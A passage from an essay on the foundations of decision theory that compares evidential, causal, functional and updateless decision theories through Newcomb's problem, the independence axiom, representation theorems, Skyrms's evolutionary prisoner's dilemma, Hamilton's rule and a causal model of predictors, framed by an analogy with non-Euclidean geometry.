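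The Allais choices illustrate the theorem. Suppose an agent first has a 0.89 chance of receiving a prize whose value she knows in advance. If she doesn't receive it, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the known prize is $1 million, her two possible plans amount to the first Allais pair, and she plans to take the certain million. If the known prize is nothing, they amount to the second pair, and she plans to gamble. But once she knows that she has missed the prize, she faces the same two options in both cases. A consequentialist has to treat them the same way, so she will break one of her plans.

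Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, imposes these requirements on every possible finite decision tree (a diagram of choices and chance events in sequence). He derives expected utility by also assuming continuity. He points out that people making real decisions can usually change their minds, so he thinks evaluating a plan once at the start isn't enough.

Giving up consequentialism allows what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, so she takes the certain million in one case and gambles in the other. Sticking to the plan also prevents anyone from taking her money by getting her to switch back and forth. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that at the later stage she either acts against her preferences or has changed them to suit the plan. *Instrumental Rationality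 Without Separability* (2018) defends a more permissive view, on which an agent may value a whole gamble for itself and not only for the outcomes it might produce. Hammond's theorem doesn't settle this, since it assumes the requirement that McClennen rejects.

Kendiukhov's preferred replacement, which comes from ergodicity economics, does depend on the environment. Ole Peters and others in that field recommend maximising the long-run growth of wealth. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets on a fair coin, gaining 50% of her wealth if she wins and losing 40% if she loses. Her expected gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if she keeps playing she will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. If she instead gains $50 or loses $40 each time, her wealth grows by an average of $5 a round. On this approach, she should maximise the expected logarithm of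 wealth in the first environment and expected wealth in the second.

A commenter on the essay replied that an agent who always maximised the expected logarithm of her wealth would behave in nearly the same way, because the logarithm is close to a straight line for bets that are small compared with her wealth. Kendiukhov answered that the two differ whenever the bets are for fixed sums. For such bets, ergodicity economics recommends considering only expected wealth, whereas an agent who uses the logarithm stays averse to risk because the logarithm is curved everywhere. With $100, for example, she would refuse a single bet to win $50 or lose $40. In a follow-up, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov concludes that no single utility function of wealth fits the growth rule in both environments, although each environment has one that does.

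None of this distinguishes between EDT, CDT and FDT, which all maximise expected utility and therefore satisfy independence. Kendiukhov makes this point in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. Independence concerns how to value a gamble, whereas the three theories differ on which gamble an act amounts to. In Newcomb's problem, they disagree about whether taking both boxes amounts to a 1% chance of finding the million or to whatever probability the agent already assigns to the million being there.

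### Wei Dai's route to updateless decision theory

In another comment on the essay, Wei Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Dai had raised the problem in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a 2009 post about agents who do not know where in the world they are.

In his example, someone copies an agent while she sleeps, and the original and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives whoever presses it vaccine A, the second gives vaccine B, and the third gives A to the original and B to the copy. The aim is for at least one of them to get an effective vaccine, so both should press the third button. The usual calculation values each possibility separately and then averages, but it cannot be applied here because the value of "I receive vaccine A" depends on what the other one receives.

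Vladimir Nesov replied that the same difficulty arises for every kind of uncertainty, and proposed evaluating whole strategies instead of single acts. Dai wrote up UDT about two months later. UDT still calculates expected utility, which Dai described as a placeholder until someone worked out how to handle mathematical uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out to Kendiukhov that a follower of UDT obeys independence when choosing between policies, since the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the utilities of possible histories. She seems to violate it only to someone who looks at one act at a time. UDT therefore keeps the independence axiom and applies it to policies, whereas Bolyai rejected the parallel postulate.

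### States that do not depend on acts

The assumption that does divide EDT from CDT is easy to miss because it is part of how Savage sets up a decision. He describes an act as a list of what would happen in each state of the world and gives each state one probability, whatever the agent does. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

This formula leads to different answers to Newcomb's problem depending on what one counts as a state. With "Box B is full" and "Box B is empty" as the states, taking both boxes wins by $1,000. But one could also draw the table like this:

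| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the same formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The payoffs and the agent's beliefs are the same as before.

In each table, the states are independent of the acts in only one sense. Whether Box B is full is causally independent of her choice, though her choice is evidence about it. Whether the predictor is right is probabilistically independent of her choice, but she can affect it, since taking both boxes when Box B is full makes the predictor wrong. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that requiring states to be probabilistically independent of acts gives EDT, and requiring them to be causally independent gives CDT. The Stanford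 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines states as things outside the decision-maker's control, which sounds like the causal reading. Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, worked out conditions under which a table gives the causal answer.

One can also drop the assumption that the probabilities are the same for every act. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) gives axioms for a theory of this kind, so dropping the assumption is consistent. But we still have to specify how the probabilities should vary. They might follow what the act is evidence for, which leads to EDT, what it causes, which leads to CDT, or what depends on the agent's decision procedure, which leads to FDT.

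The requirement that states be independent of acts is the best candidate for decision theory's equivalent of Euclid's fifth postulate, though the analogy is imperfect. Bolyai denied Euclid's postulate, whereas evidentialists and causalists can both accept the independence requirement and disagree about what "independent" means.

### The argument in four premises

The comparison with geometry then suggests this argument:

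1. Each of the rival decision theories is consistent.
2. Consistency therefore cannot choose between them.
3. Once we know what follows from each theory, calling one of them "correct", without saying for what, tells us nothing more.
4. The environment, and in particular whether it contains predictors or copies of the agent, selects the theory that applies.

The conclusion is environment-relativism, the view that a decision theory is correct only relative to a kind of environment.

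None of the writers above gives this argument. Binmore holds something like premise 4, but about small and large worlds. Kendiukhov defends a version of premises 1 and 2 for the independence axiom. In *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov adds that whether a combination of rules is acceptable depends on the environments an agent expects and on what one demands of the agent. The four premises don't include the second condition.

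Premise 3 depends on what "correct" means, and premise 4 depends on how well followers of each theory do in different environments. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved many results relevant to premises 1 and 2.

### What the representation theorems prove

To show that a decision theory is consistent in the sense geometers care about, we only have to invent an agent, give her probabilities and utilities, and rank her options by the theory's formula. Representation theorems go in the other, harder direction. They start from an agent's preferences and show that, if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit some assignment of probabilities and utilities.

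Savage proved such a theorem for preferences between acts. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, she ranks acts by the formula in the previous part. Her probabilities are unique, and her utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. But this uniqueness assumes that an outcome is worth the same to her in every state. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $1 if it rains and winning $1 if it stays dry. Her bets would be the same whether she thought rain 50% likely and valued a dollar equally in any weather, or thought rain one-third likely and valued a dollar twice as much in the rain.

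We cannot use Savage's theorem to choose between EDT and CDT, because it applies to whatever states we supply. The theorem also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including many that no one could bring about, such as one that leaves her dry and without an umbrella in a downpour.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, avoided these imaginary acts by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which the agent ranks by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem. One of its main axioms is that "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, ranks somewhere between A and B. Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit the formula

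U(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

which is EDT's. It gives the same answer for any set of states, so both Newcomb tables lead to one-boxing.

The price is that an agent's preferences no longer determine her probabilities. If we set the utility of a certain truth at zero, we can choose a number c and replace every probability and utility as follows:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × U(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + c × U(A))

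As long as 1 + c × U(A) is positive for every proposition, the new numbers fit the same preferences. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with utilities of −1 and 1. Taking c = 0.5 gives rain a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2, and dry weather a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3. In both versions, the average utility is zero and the agent prefers dry weather. Her preferences don't determine which probabilities are hers, unless her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, in which case c has to be zero.

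James Joyce, in his 1999 book on the foundations of CDT, restored unique probabilities by starting from the agent's comparisons of likelihood as well as her preferences. He also used a more general formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) × U(A, S)

Here P(S ‖ A) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. The formula gives EDT if supposing A means learning that A is true, and CDT if it means bringing A about. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* describes Joyce's result as showing that the two theories share one formula and differ in their rule for supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT fits the same scheme. But FDT still lacks a general account of subjunctive dependence, so the claim that it is consistent holds only for problems where someone has specified the dependence by hand.

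Joyce's theorem does not determine which supposition rule an agent ought to use, and there are many more than the three familiar ones. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga notes that the ordinary "if" in a counterfactual version of CDT can be replaced with any conditional that meets a few weak constraints. Most of the resulting theories have no defenders, so the consistency of a decision theory is weak evidence in its favour. Hyperbolic geometry was interesting because people had expected it to be inconsistent for two thousand years, but hardly anyone expected EDT or CDT to be inconsistent.

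### Modelling one theory inside another

Klein's disc showed that a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. Similarly, EDT can reproduce CDT's figures for Newcomb's problem if the agent has different beliefs about the predictor. An undecided follower of CDT who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, gives Box B a 50% chance of being full. She therefore values taking both boxes at $501,000 and taking one at $500,000. A follower of EDT who thinks the predictor tossed a coin also gives Box B a 50% chance of being full, whatever she does, so she gets the same figures.

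One can also model EDT inside CDT. A follower of CDT might assign 98% probability to her choice somehow causing the million to be there or not, 1% to the box being full regardless, and 1% to it being empty regardless. She would then value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as a normal follower of EDT does. So a follower of EDT chooses like a causalist who believes in backward causation, just as a follower of CDT chooses like an evidentialist who does not believe in the predictor.

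Klein's disc works for every theorem at once, whereas these models would need a different stand-in for each new problem. Suppose the undecided agent takes both boxes, and before she opens Box B someone unexpectedly offers her a bet that wins $1 if the box is empty and loses $3 if it is full. She now thinks the box is 99% likely to be empty, so she accepts. The evidentialist who stood in for her still thinks the chance is 50%, so he refuses.

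A more serious difference is in what the translations change. In Klein's, "line" means "chord", so someone can accept both geometries without contradicting herself. Here the translation changes the agent's beliefs, and "take both boxes" still means taking both boxes. If an agent actually believes the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT and CDT recommend different choices, and she can follow only one of them. Saying that CDT is about what one "causally ought" to do and EDT about what one "evidentially ought" to do would remove the contradiction, much as Hilbert let "line" mean whatever satisfied the axioms, but she would still have to decide how many boxes to take.

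### Stronger kinds of consistency

Premise 2 is safe if consistency means freedom from contradiction. Like Saccheri, a two-boxer who finds EDT repugnant to the nature of rational choice has not found a contradiction. But decision theorists often mean more by consistency. They may require, for instance, that an agent carry out her plans or never pay to avoid free information, and the rival theories do not meet these requirements equally well.

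In one exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the closed box unless she pays £100,000. A follower of EDT should pay. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and she can expect only about £11,000 if the predictor's 99% accuracy extends to that choice. If she pays, she will take one box and can expect £890,000 after the payment. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, because she intends to take both boxes anyway. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* reports Nielsen's theorem that, among expected-utility theories of a certain kind, free information is never harmful if and only if the agent supposes her acts in one of the ways that CDT allows and updates her probabilities in the standard way.

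The requirement to carry out plans counts against CDT instead. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box, but without such a contract she takes both. A follower of UDT keeps to her plan, but with transparent boxes this means leaving $1,000 that she can see and wants. People could use consistency in this stronger sense to choose between the theories only if they first agreed which of these requirements a rational agent has to meet.

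## Environments with no predictor and environments with copies

EDT and CDT give the same advice about most decisions people face. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, concludes that intuitions about familiar decisions therefore cannot settle which theory is right. He rejects CDT for other reasons, including that it is more complicated than EDT and that it sometimes condemns every available act as irrational.

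We would expect this agreement from the comparison with geometry, since Euclid's geometry is very nearly right for small regions of a curved space. We can calculate how much the two theories differ in any given case with a little algebra.

### The gap between evidential and causal value

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, puts both theories in one framework, using states K that matter to the agent's payoff but that her act does not affect. For an act A, subtracting CDT's total from EDT's gives

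(EDT's value for A) − (CDT's value for A) = Σ [P(K | A) − P(K)] × U(A, K)

The bracket is how much the agent's probability for K would change if she learned that she was doing A. When doing A is no evidence about any state, every bracket is zero and the theories assign A the same value. For example, calling heads or tails on a fair coin is no evidence about how the coin will land.

In Newcomb's problem the bracketed terms are large. Suppose an undecided agent faces a 99% accurate predictor and gives Box B a 50% chance of being full. One-boxing would raise that chance to 99%, which adds 0.49 × $1,000,000, or $490,000, to its causal value of $500,000. Taking both boxes would lower the chance to 1%, which subtracts $490,000 from its causal value of $501,000.

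The formula also limits how much the theories can differ. If an act changes the probability of any set of states by at most δ, its two values differ by at most δ times the gap between its best and worst payoffs. For example, if δ is a tenth of a percentage point and the payoffs range over $100, each act's two values are within 10 cents of each other. The theories can then rank two acts differently only if each theory's values for those acts are within 20 cents of each other.

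A weak correlation still matters when a lot is at stake. At Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, the chance that Box B is full is 50.05% for a one-boxer and 49.95% for a two-boxer. With a million dollars at stake, that difference is worth $1,000, which exactly cancels the $1,000 in Box A.

The error from treating a curved triangle as flat grows with the triangle's area. Similarly, the error in decision theory grows with the stakes and with the correlation between acts and states. But even a small hyperbolic triangle differs slightly from a Euclidean one, whereas EDT and CDT agree exactly whenever acts and states are independent. When options are nearly tied, even a small difference in how the two theories evaluate them can reverse the choice.

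### Correlation without a predictor

EDT and CDT can disagree even where there are no predictors or copies, which is inconvenient for environment-relativism. This can happen when an act and a state have a common cause, as in the smoking lesion.

Going to the doctor is a more ordinary example. Suppose 10% of people have an illness, and that 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have symptoms. Whether or not they are ill, 80% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 5% of people without symptoms do. About 39% of the people who see a doctor are ill, compared with about 3% of those who stay at home.

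Suppose the illness reduces an agent's utility by 1,000 units, treatment halves that loss, and a visit to the doctor reduces her utility by 20. If she somehow ignores whether she has symptoms, EDT assigns −216 to a visit and −34 to staying at home, so she avoids the doctor because going would be evidence that she is ill. CDT uses the 10% probability of illness for both acts and assigns −70 to going and −100 to staying, so under CDT she goes.

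But she can tell whether she has symptoms. If she has them, her chance of being ill is 50% whether or not she sees a doctor. Under both theories, a visit is then worth −270 and staying at home −500, so she goes.

This is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed for EDT. If T is what the agent knows about her own symptoms, beliefs and desires, the defence works when

P(K | A and T) = P(K | T)

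Once she has taken T into account, doing A gives her no further evidence about K, so every bracket in the difference formula is zero. Schwarz notes in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that the philosopher Arif Ahmed also endorses the defence.

So the defence deals with many common causes, but only when the cause works through something the agent can detect in herself. If the smoking lesion acted only on the last step between deciding and acting, or if the smoker were badly mistaken about her own desires, the correlation could survive.

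Copies are an even harder case for the defence. An agent may know exactly what she wants and believes but not yet know what she will decide. If someone else is reasoning in the same way from the same starting point, her eventual choice is still evidence about his.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey himself came to think that his formula goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he proposed that an agent should choose only a ratifiable act, one that still looks best on the assumption that she has decided to do it. Skyrms made this precise. The value of an act B, given that the agent settles on A, is

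U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × U(B, K)

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if the agent settles on one-boxing, Box B is probably full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000, but taking both boxes would be worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she settles on taking both, doing so is worth $11,000, while one-boxing would be worth only $10,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act, so an evidentialist who accepts Jeffrey's requirement makes the same choice as a causalist.

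Skyrms points out that the requirement makes sense only after someone has divided the problem into a set of acts and a set of states that the acts don't influence. Making this division takes causal judgement, which EDT was meant to do without. Once we have the division, using the causal formula directly is simpler.

Ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree everywhere either. In a problem that Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a friendly and infallible predictor rewards the agent for doing what it predicted. She gets 1 for matching the prediction with Act 1, 2 for matching it with Act 2, and nothing for a mismatch. Both acts are ratifiable. If she starts out 90% sure that she will do Act 1, CDT values the acts at 0.9 and 0.2, while EDT values them at 1 and 2. As she grows more certain of Act 1, CDT's values approach 1 and 0, while EDT's don't change.

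He proved that this difficulty is general. If an agent's probabilities change smoothly as she deliberates and never expose her to a sure loss, EDT and CDT will fail to converge from some starting points. With a hostile predictor, which penalises whatever act it foresaw, there may be no ratifiable act. Horwich's complaint that CDT can rule out every option seems to fit such a case.

Copies' actions can also stay correlated after they have decided what to do. Jeffrey reported an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with her clone. If she might slip and do what she decided against, and her clone is liable to slip in the same way, what she actually does is evidence about what the clone does. She cannot remove this correlation by reflecting beforehand.

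### Max and Moritz

*Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1994) gives a numerical example in which two players, Max and Moritz, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Max's payoffs are as follows, and Moritz's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Moritz cooperates | Moritz defects |
|---|---|---|
| Max cooperates | 0.9 | 0 |
| Max defects | 1 | 0.6 |

Before deciding, Max thinks Moritz is equally likely to cooperate or defect. He also thinks they are so alike that, whatever he does, there is a 90% chance that Moritz does the same.

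Savage's formula, with Moritz's choice as the state, uses the 50% figure for both acts. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Jeffrey's formula uses the probabilities given each act. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Max defects under CDT and cooperates under EDT.

Cooperating can still be better under Jeffrey's formula if the boys are somewhat less similar. Let m be the chance that their choices match, and suppose it is the same whichever act Max chooses. Cooperating is then worth 0.9m and defecting is worth (1 − m) + 0.6m, so cooperating is better when 1.3m is greater than 1, or when m is above about 0.77. Under Savage's formula, defecting is better whatever m is. Even if Max were certain that Moritz would cooperate, defecting would be better by 0.1.

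Under FDT, it also matters why the boys' choices match. Max should cooperate if the boys run nearly the same decision procedure, but defect if the match comes from a shared influence that bypasses their reasoning. The right act under FDT can therefore differ between two environments with the same payoffs and the same correlation.

### Evolution with the same payoffs

Skyrms then applied the two formulas to natural selection, where nobody deliberates. Suppose half the organisms in a large population are born to cooperate and half to defect. They meet in pairs and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs.

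If pairing is random, cooperators and defectors both have a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator. Their average payoffs then match Savage's formula, at 0.45 for cooperators and 0.80 for defectors, and only 36% of the next generation are cooperators.

Now suppose that 90% of each type meet their own type. The averages become 0.81 and 0.64, as in Jeffrey's formula, and cooperators make up 56% of the next generation. They increase even though defecting dominates, because most of the benefits of cooperation go to other cooperators. If each type met only itself, cooperators would average 0.9 and defectors 0.6. Skyrms showed more generally that perfect correlation always favours the strategy that does best against itself.

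The correlation can arise in many ways, for example when relatives interact mainly with one another, offspring stay close to where they were born, or cooperators recognise each other and pair up. The mechanism affects fitness only through how often each type meets each other type.

I think this is the best example of an environment determining which formula is right. Once a biologist knows how the organisms pair up, there is no room for dispute about which calculation will correctly predict the next generation.

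### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how helping others could evolve even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction. Skyrms (2002) derives Hamilton's rule from Jeffrey's formula in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*.

Suppose that cooperating costs an organism c and gives its partner a benefit b, whatever the partner does. With C for cooperating, D for defecting and a baseline fitness of w₀, the average fitnesses are

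Fitness(C) = w₀ − c + b × P(partner is C | C)

Fitness(D) = w₀ + b × P(partner is C | D)

Cooperators do better when the first total exceeds the second. The baseline cancels, which leaves

R × b > c, where R = P(partner is C | C) − P(partner is C | D)

This is Hamilton's rule. R measures how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to have a cooperative partner. If pairing is random, R is zero and cooperation cannot spread. Biologists often estimate R from family trees, which give one-half for full siblings and one-quarter for half-siblings. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, it spreads among full siblings, since half of 3 is more than 1, but not among half-siblings, since a quarter of 3 is less than 1.

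Hamilton's method started from the payoffs under random pairing and added a correction for relatedness. Skyrms identifies this correction as Jeffrey's value minus Savage's, which is the difference formula again. Under Savage's formula, defecting always does better by c in this game. The correction raises a cooperator's fitness by b × [P(C | C) − P(C)] and lowers a defector's by b × [P(D | D) − P(D)], where each P is the probability of the partner's type. Together these changes shift the comparison towards cooperating by R × b, so cooperation spreads when R × b is greater than c.

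A popular shortcut is to add R times the partner's payoff to each of the organism's own payoffs and then treat the partner's behaviour as fixed. Skyrms found that this can give badly wrong results. In one of his examples, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones only ever meet their own type, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation takes over. The shortcut seems to imply that the population will settle into a mixture of types instead, because R is 1 among clones and the adjusted payoffs are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 for each member of a mixed pair.

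Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, showed when the shortcut works. Suppose an agent cares about her partner's payoff R times as much as she cares about her own. If costs and benefits are additive, she gains R × b − c by cooperating, whatever her partner does, so she cooperates exactly when selection favours cooperation. If the value of help depends on what the partner does, this can fail, as it does for the clones. In Okasha and Martens's model, a different adjustment that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 still works. It replaces each payoff with R times what the organism would get if its partner did the same as it does, plus (1 − R) times what it gets from the partner's actual behaviour. For the clones this gives 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, as it should.

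Max and Moritz's payoffs aren't additive either. Having a cooperative partner is worth 0.9 to a cooperator but only 0.4 to a defector. If R is one-half, a cooperator's average payoff is 0.45 + 0.45p and a defector's is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the share of cooperators in the population. Cooperators do better only when they make up more than 60% of the population, so knowing how strongly the organisms are correlated isn't always enough to predict which type will spread.

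Grafen's adjustment lets a biologist keep Savage's formula by moving the correlation from the probabilities into the payoffs. This resembles keeping Euclid's geometry by adding a force that distorts every ruler. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens gives a reason to prefer a causal description, at least for Hamilton's theory. Hamilton's method credits an organism with the effects of its behaviour on others. An alternative method counts the organism's own offspring, including those it owes to its partners' help. The two are mathematically equivalent, but Martens argues that only Hamilton's separates the causes properly, and that it has a structure like CDT's. The success of Jeffrey's formula in biology is therefore weak evidence that evolution is evidentialist in any deeper sense.

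### Whether the environment selected the theory

Skyrms holds that correlation calls for different theories in evolution and in rational choice, so he did not conclude that Max should cooperate. He uses Jeffrey's formula for fitness, but he thinks Savage's formula gives the right answer for an agent whose act is evidence about states she can't influence.

This is awkward for environment-relativism, because the two cases can have identical numbers. Max's payoffs, his 50% estimate and the 90% chance of a match could all describe an organism in the population with correlated pairing. Skyrms would still use 0.81 and 0.64 for the organism and 0.45 and 0.80 for Max, because he is asking a different question about each. The biologist wants to know which type leaves more offspring on average, and Max wants to know what he would gain by acting differently while Moritz's choice stays the same.

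An evidentialist would reject this division and use Jeffrey's formula for Max too. She can point out that, among people like Max, those who cooperate do better on average than those who defect. Skyrms can accept that and reply that Max's own act doesn't change which kind of partner he has. They agree about the whole environment, including the correlation, and still disagree about what Max should do.

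An environment-relativist could respond by adding a performance measure, a stated standard for ranking decision theories. In the population with correlated pairing, cooperation does better if the measure is the average payoff of everyone who makes a given choice, but defection does better if the measure is what one individual would gain by changing her act alone. Once someone has chosen a measure, the environment does determine which theory is better, but this claim is weaker than premise 4, which is stated in terms of the environment alone.

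Even average payoffs can be ambiguous when agents respond to one another. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a population in which a third always cooperate, a third always defect (standing in for followers of CDT), and a third follow FDT. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1.

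Suppose first that the FDT agents can recognise each other and the other two types. They cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, which earns them the highest average, 7. The defectors average 6 and the unconditional cooperators 3. Pairing is random, but the FDT agents' choices are still correlated with their partners'.

If FDT agents cannot tell whom they are facing, they have to make the same choice every time. By cooperating, an FDT agent gains 3 when her partner is another FDT agent, because the partner then cooperates too, and loses 3 when the partner is of either other type. She should therefore cooperate if FDT agents make up more than half the population. Suppose they make up 60%, and each other type makes up 20%. FDT agents average 5.8 by cooperating and would average only 5.2 if they all defected. But when FDT agents cooperate, the defectors average 8.8, so the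 defectors leave more offspring and the share of FDT agents falls, even though the FDT agents have chosen the better of the two outputs available to their procedure.

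## Environments with predictors

Two environments can each contain a predictor who has been right 99% of the time, yet followers of EDT can earn far more than followers of CDT in one and slightly less in the other. The difference depends on whether the predictor's forecasts would change if people started deciding in a new way. An environment-relativist who assigns CDT to worlds without predictors and EDT or FDT to worlds with them therefore needs to describe the environments in more detail.

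### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the usual version of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which of two games the agent is playing. Newcomb told Benford that he would take only Box B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to break up the probability that a given choice and a given prediction occur together:

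P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

A one-boxer reasons with the first line. She assumes that the predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), the chance of each prediction given each choice, and that she is free to set P(y). If the predictor is perfect, she earns the most by setting her probability of one-boxing to 1. A two-boxer reasons with the second line. She assumes that the predictor has already fixed P(g), and because she doesn't know the prediction, her probability of two-boxing must be the same whatever it was. Taking both boxes then earns her $1,000 more than taking one, for any value of P(g).

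Both calculations are correct, but they cannot describe the same game. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the agent takes each option half the time. Then she takes one box in 90% of the cases where the box is full and in only 10% of the cases where it is empty. Her choice is therefore correlated with the prediction, but the second calculation requires the two to be independent. The same conflict arises for almost any accuracy better than chance, so Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) similarly argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make opposite assumptions about whether the prediction would have been different if the choice had been different.

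However, few causal theorists would accept the second game as a model of their view. They agree that choices and predictions are correlated, but they attribute this to something other than what the agent does now, such as a common cause. Wolpert and Benford's model contains only the choice and the prediction, so it cannot represent a common cause.

### A model with a variable for the theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds the missing variables. The model is a set of structural equations, each of which specifies how one variable gets its value from its causes. For Newcomb's problem the variables are:

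- D, the decision theory the agent follows
- M, her beliefs about the situation
- G, everything else about her that the predictor uses, such as her age or education
- Y, the prediction, which is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing
- A, her act, which is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing
- U, her payoff

If x is the small sum and z the large one, her payoff is

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

G can influence her theory, her beliefs, her act and the prediction. Her act cannot influence the prediction, because the prediction was made first, and the prediction cannot influence her act, because she doesn't know what it was. But her theory may influence the prediction directly, for instance if it shows in her eye movements or brain activity.

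Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare that a theory gets a case right without specifying a standard. His own standard is that of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and who wants the highest average payoff. He writes this measure as E(U(d)), the average payoff if everyone followed theory d. Someone could reject the policy-maker's standard, but it does make the comparison exact. In Newcomb's problem,

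E(U(d)) = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × [1 − P(Y(d) = 1)]

where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result if everyone followed d.

If everyone followed CDT, everyone would take both boxes and collect the extra x. If everyone followed EDT, everyone would take one box, provided that the observed correlation between acts and predictions is strong enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction is higher when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT:

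Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1)

If a population switches from EDT to CDT, each person gains x but loses zΔ on average, where Δ is the increase in the chance of a two-boxing prediction. CDT therefore does better only when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 when x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000.

This result assumes that people's beliefs are correct wherever their theory relies on them. It also assumes that two theories that recommend the same act to everyone give their followers the same chance of being predicted to two-box. Without the second assumption, followers of one two-boxing theory might be harder to predict than followers of another and earn more for that reason alone.

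A theory could also tell people to choose at random, and this sometimes beats both CDT and EDT. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever choice is more likely. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time will always find Box B full and average $1,000,490. Nozick prevented this in his original article by having the predictor leave Box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

Sjölander also proves a more general result in favour of CDT. Suppose again that people's beliefs are correct, and that their theory affects their payoffs only through the act it leads them to perform. Then CDT does at least as well as any theory that recommends the same act to everyone, including EDT as he defines it. This is because adopting a theory then has the same average effect on payoffs as performing the act it recommends, and CDT by definition recommends the act with the best average effect.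 The theorem does not apply to Newcomb's problem when D influences Y, since the theory then does not affect the payoff only through the act.

CDT can still do worse than a theory whose advice varies from person to person. Suppose 70% of a population would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off not smoking, with a payoff of 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. In Sjölander's version of CDT, everyone considers the average effect of smoking, so everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.7. In what he calls personal decision theory, each person considers the effect on herself, which raises the average to 1. He suspects that some writers on CDT meant this all along. The two theories agree in Newcomb's problem, because everyone gains $1,000 by taking the second box.

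### Accuracy and responsiveness

The ratio x/z appears in the model twice. An EDT follower takes one box when

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, this requires an accuracy above 0.5005, which is Lewis's figure. The left-hand side measures how well predictions match choices in the existing population, while Δ measures how far predictions would move if people changed theories. We can calculate a predictor's accuracy from past predictions and choices, but its responsiveness depends on what would happen under a change that may never have been tried.

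In a hypothetical population, half the people went to North School and half to South School, and 99% of North's graduates take one box while 99% of South's take both. One predictor looks up which school a person attended and predicts accordingly. Another scans the person's brain shortly before she chooses and reads what she is about to do, with a 1% chance of error. Both predictors have been right 99% of the time. A policy-maker then retrains all the adults in a single decision theory.

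| | Predictor who looks up schools | Predictor who scans brains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 99% | 99% |
| Δ | 0 | 0.98 |
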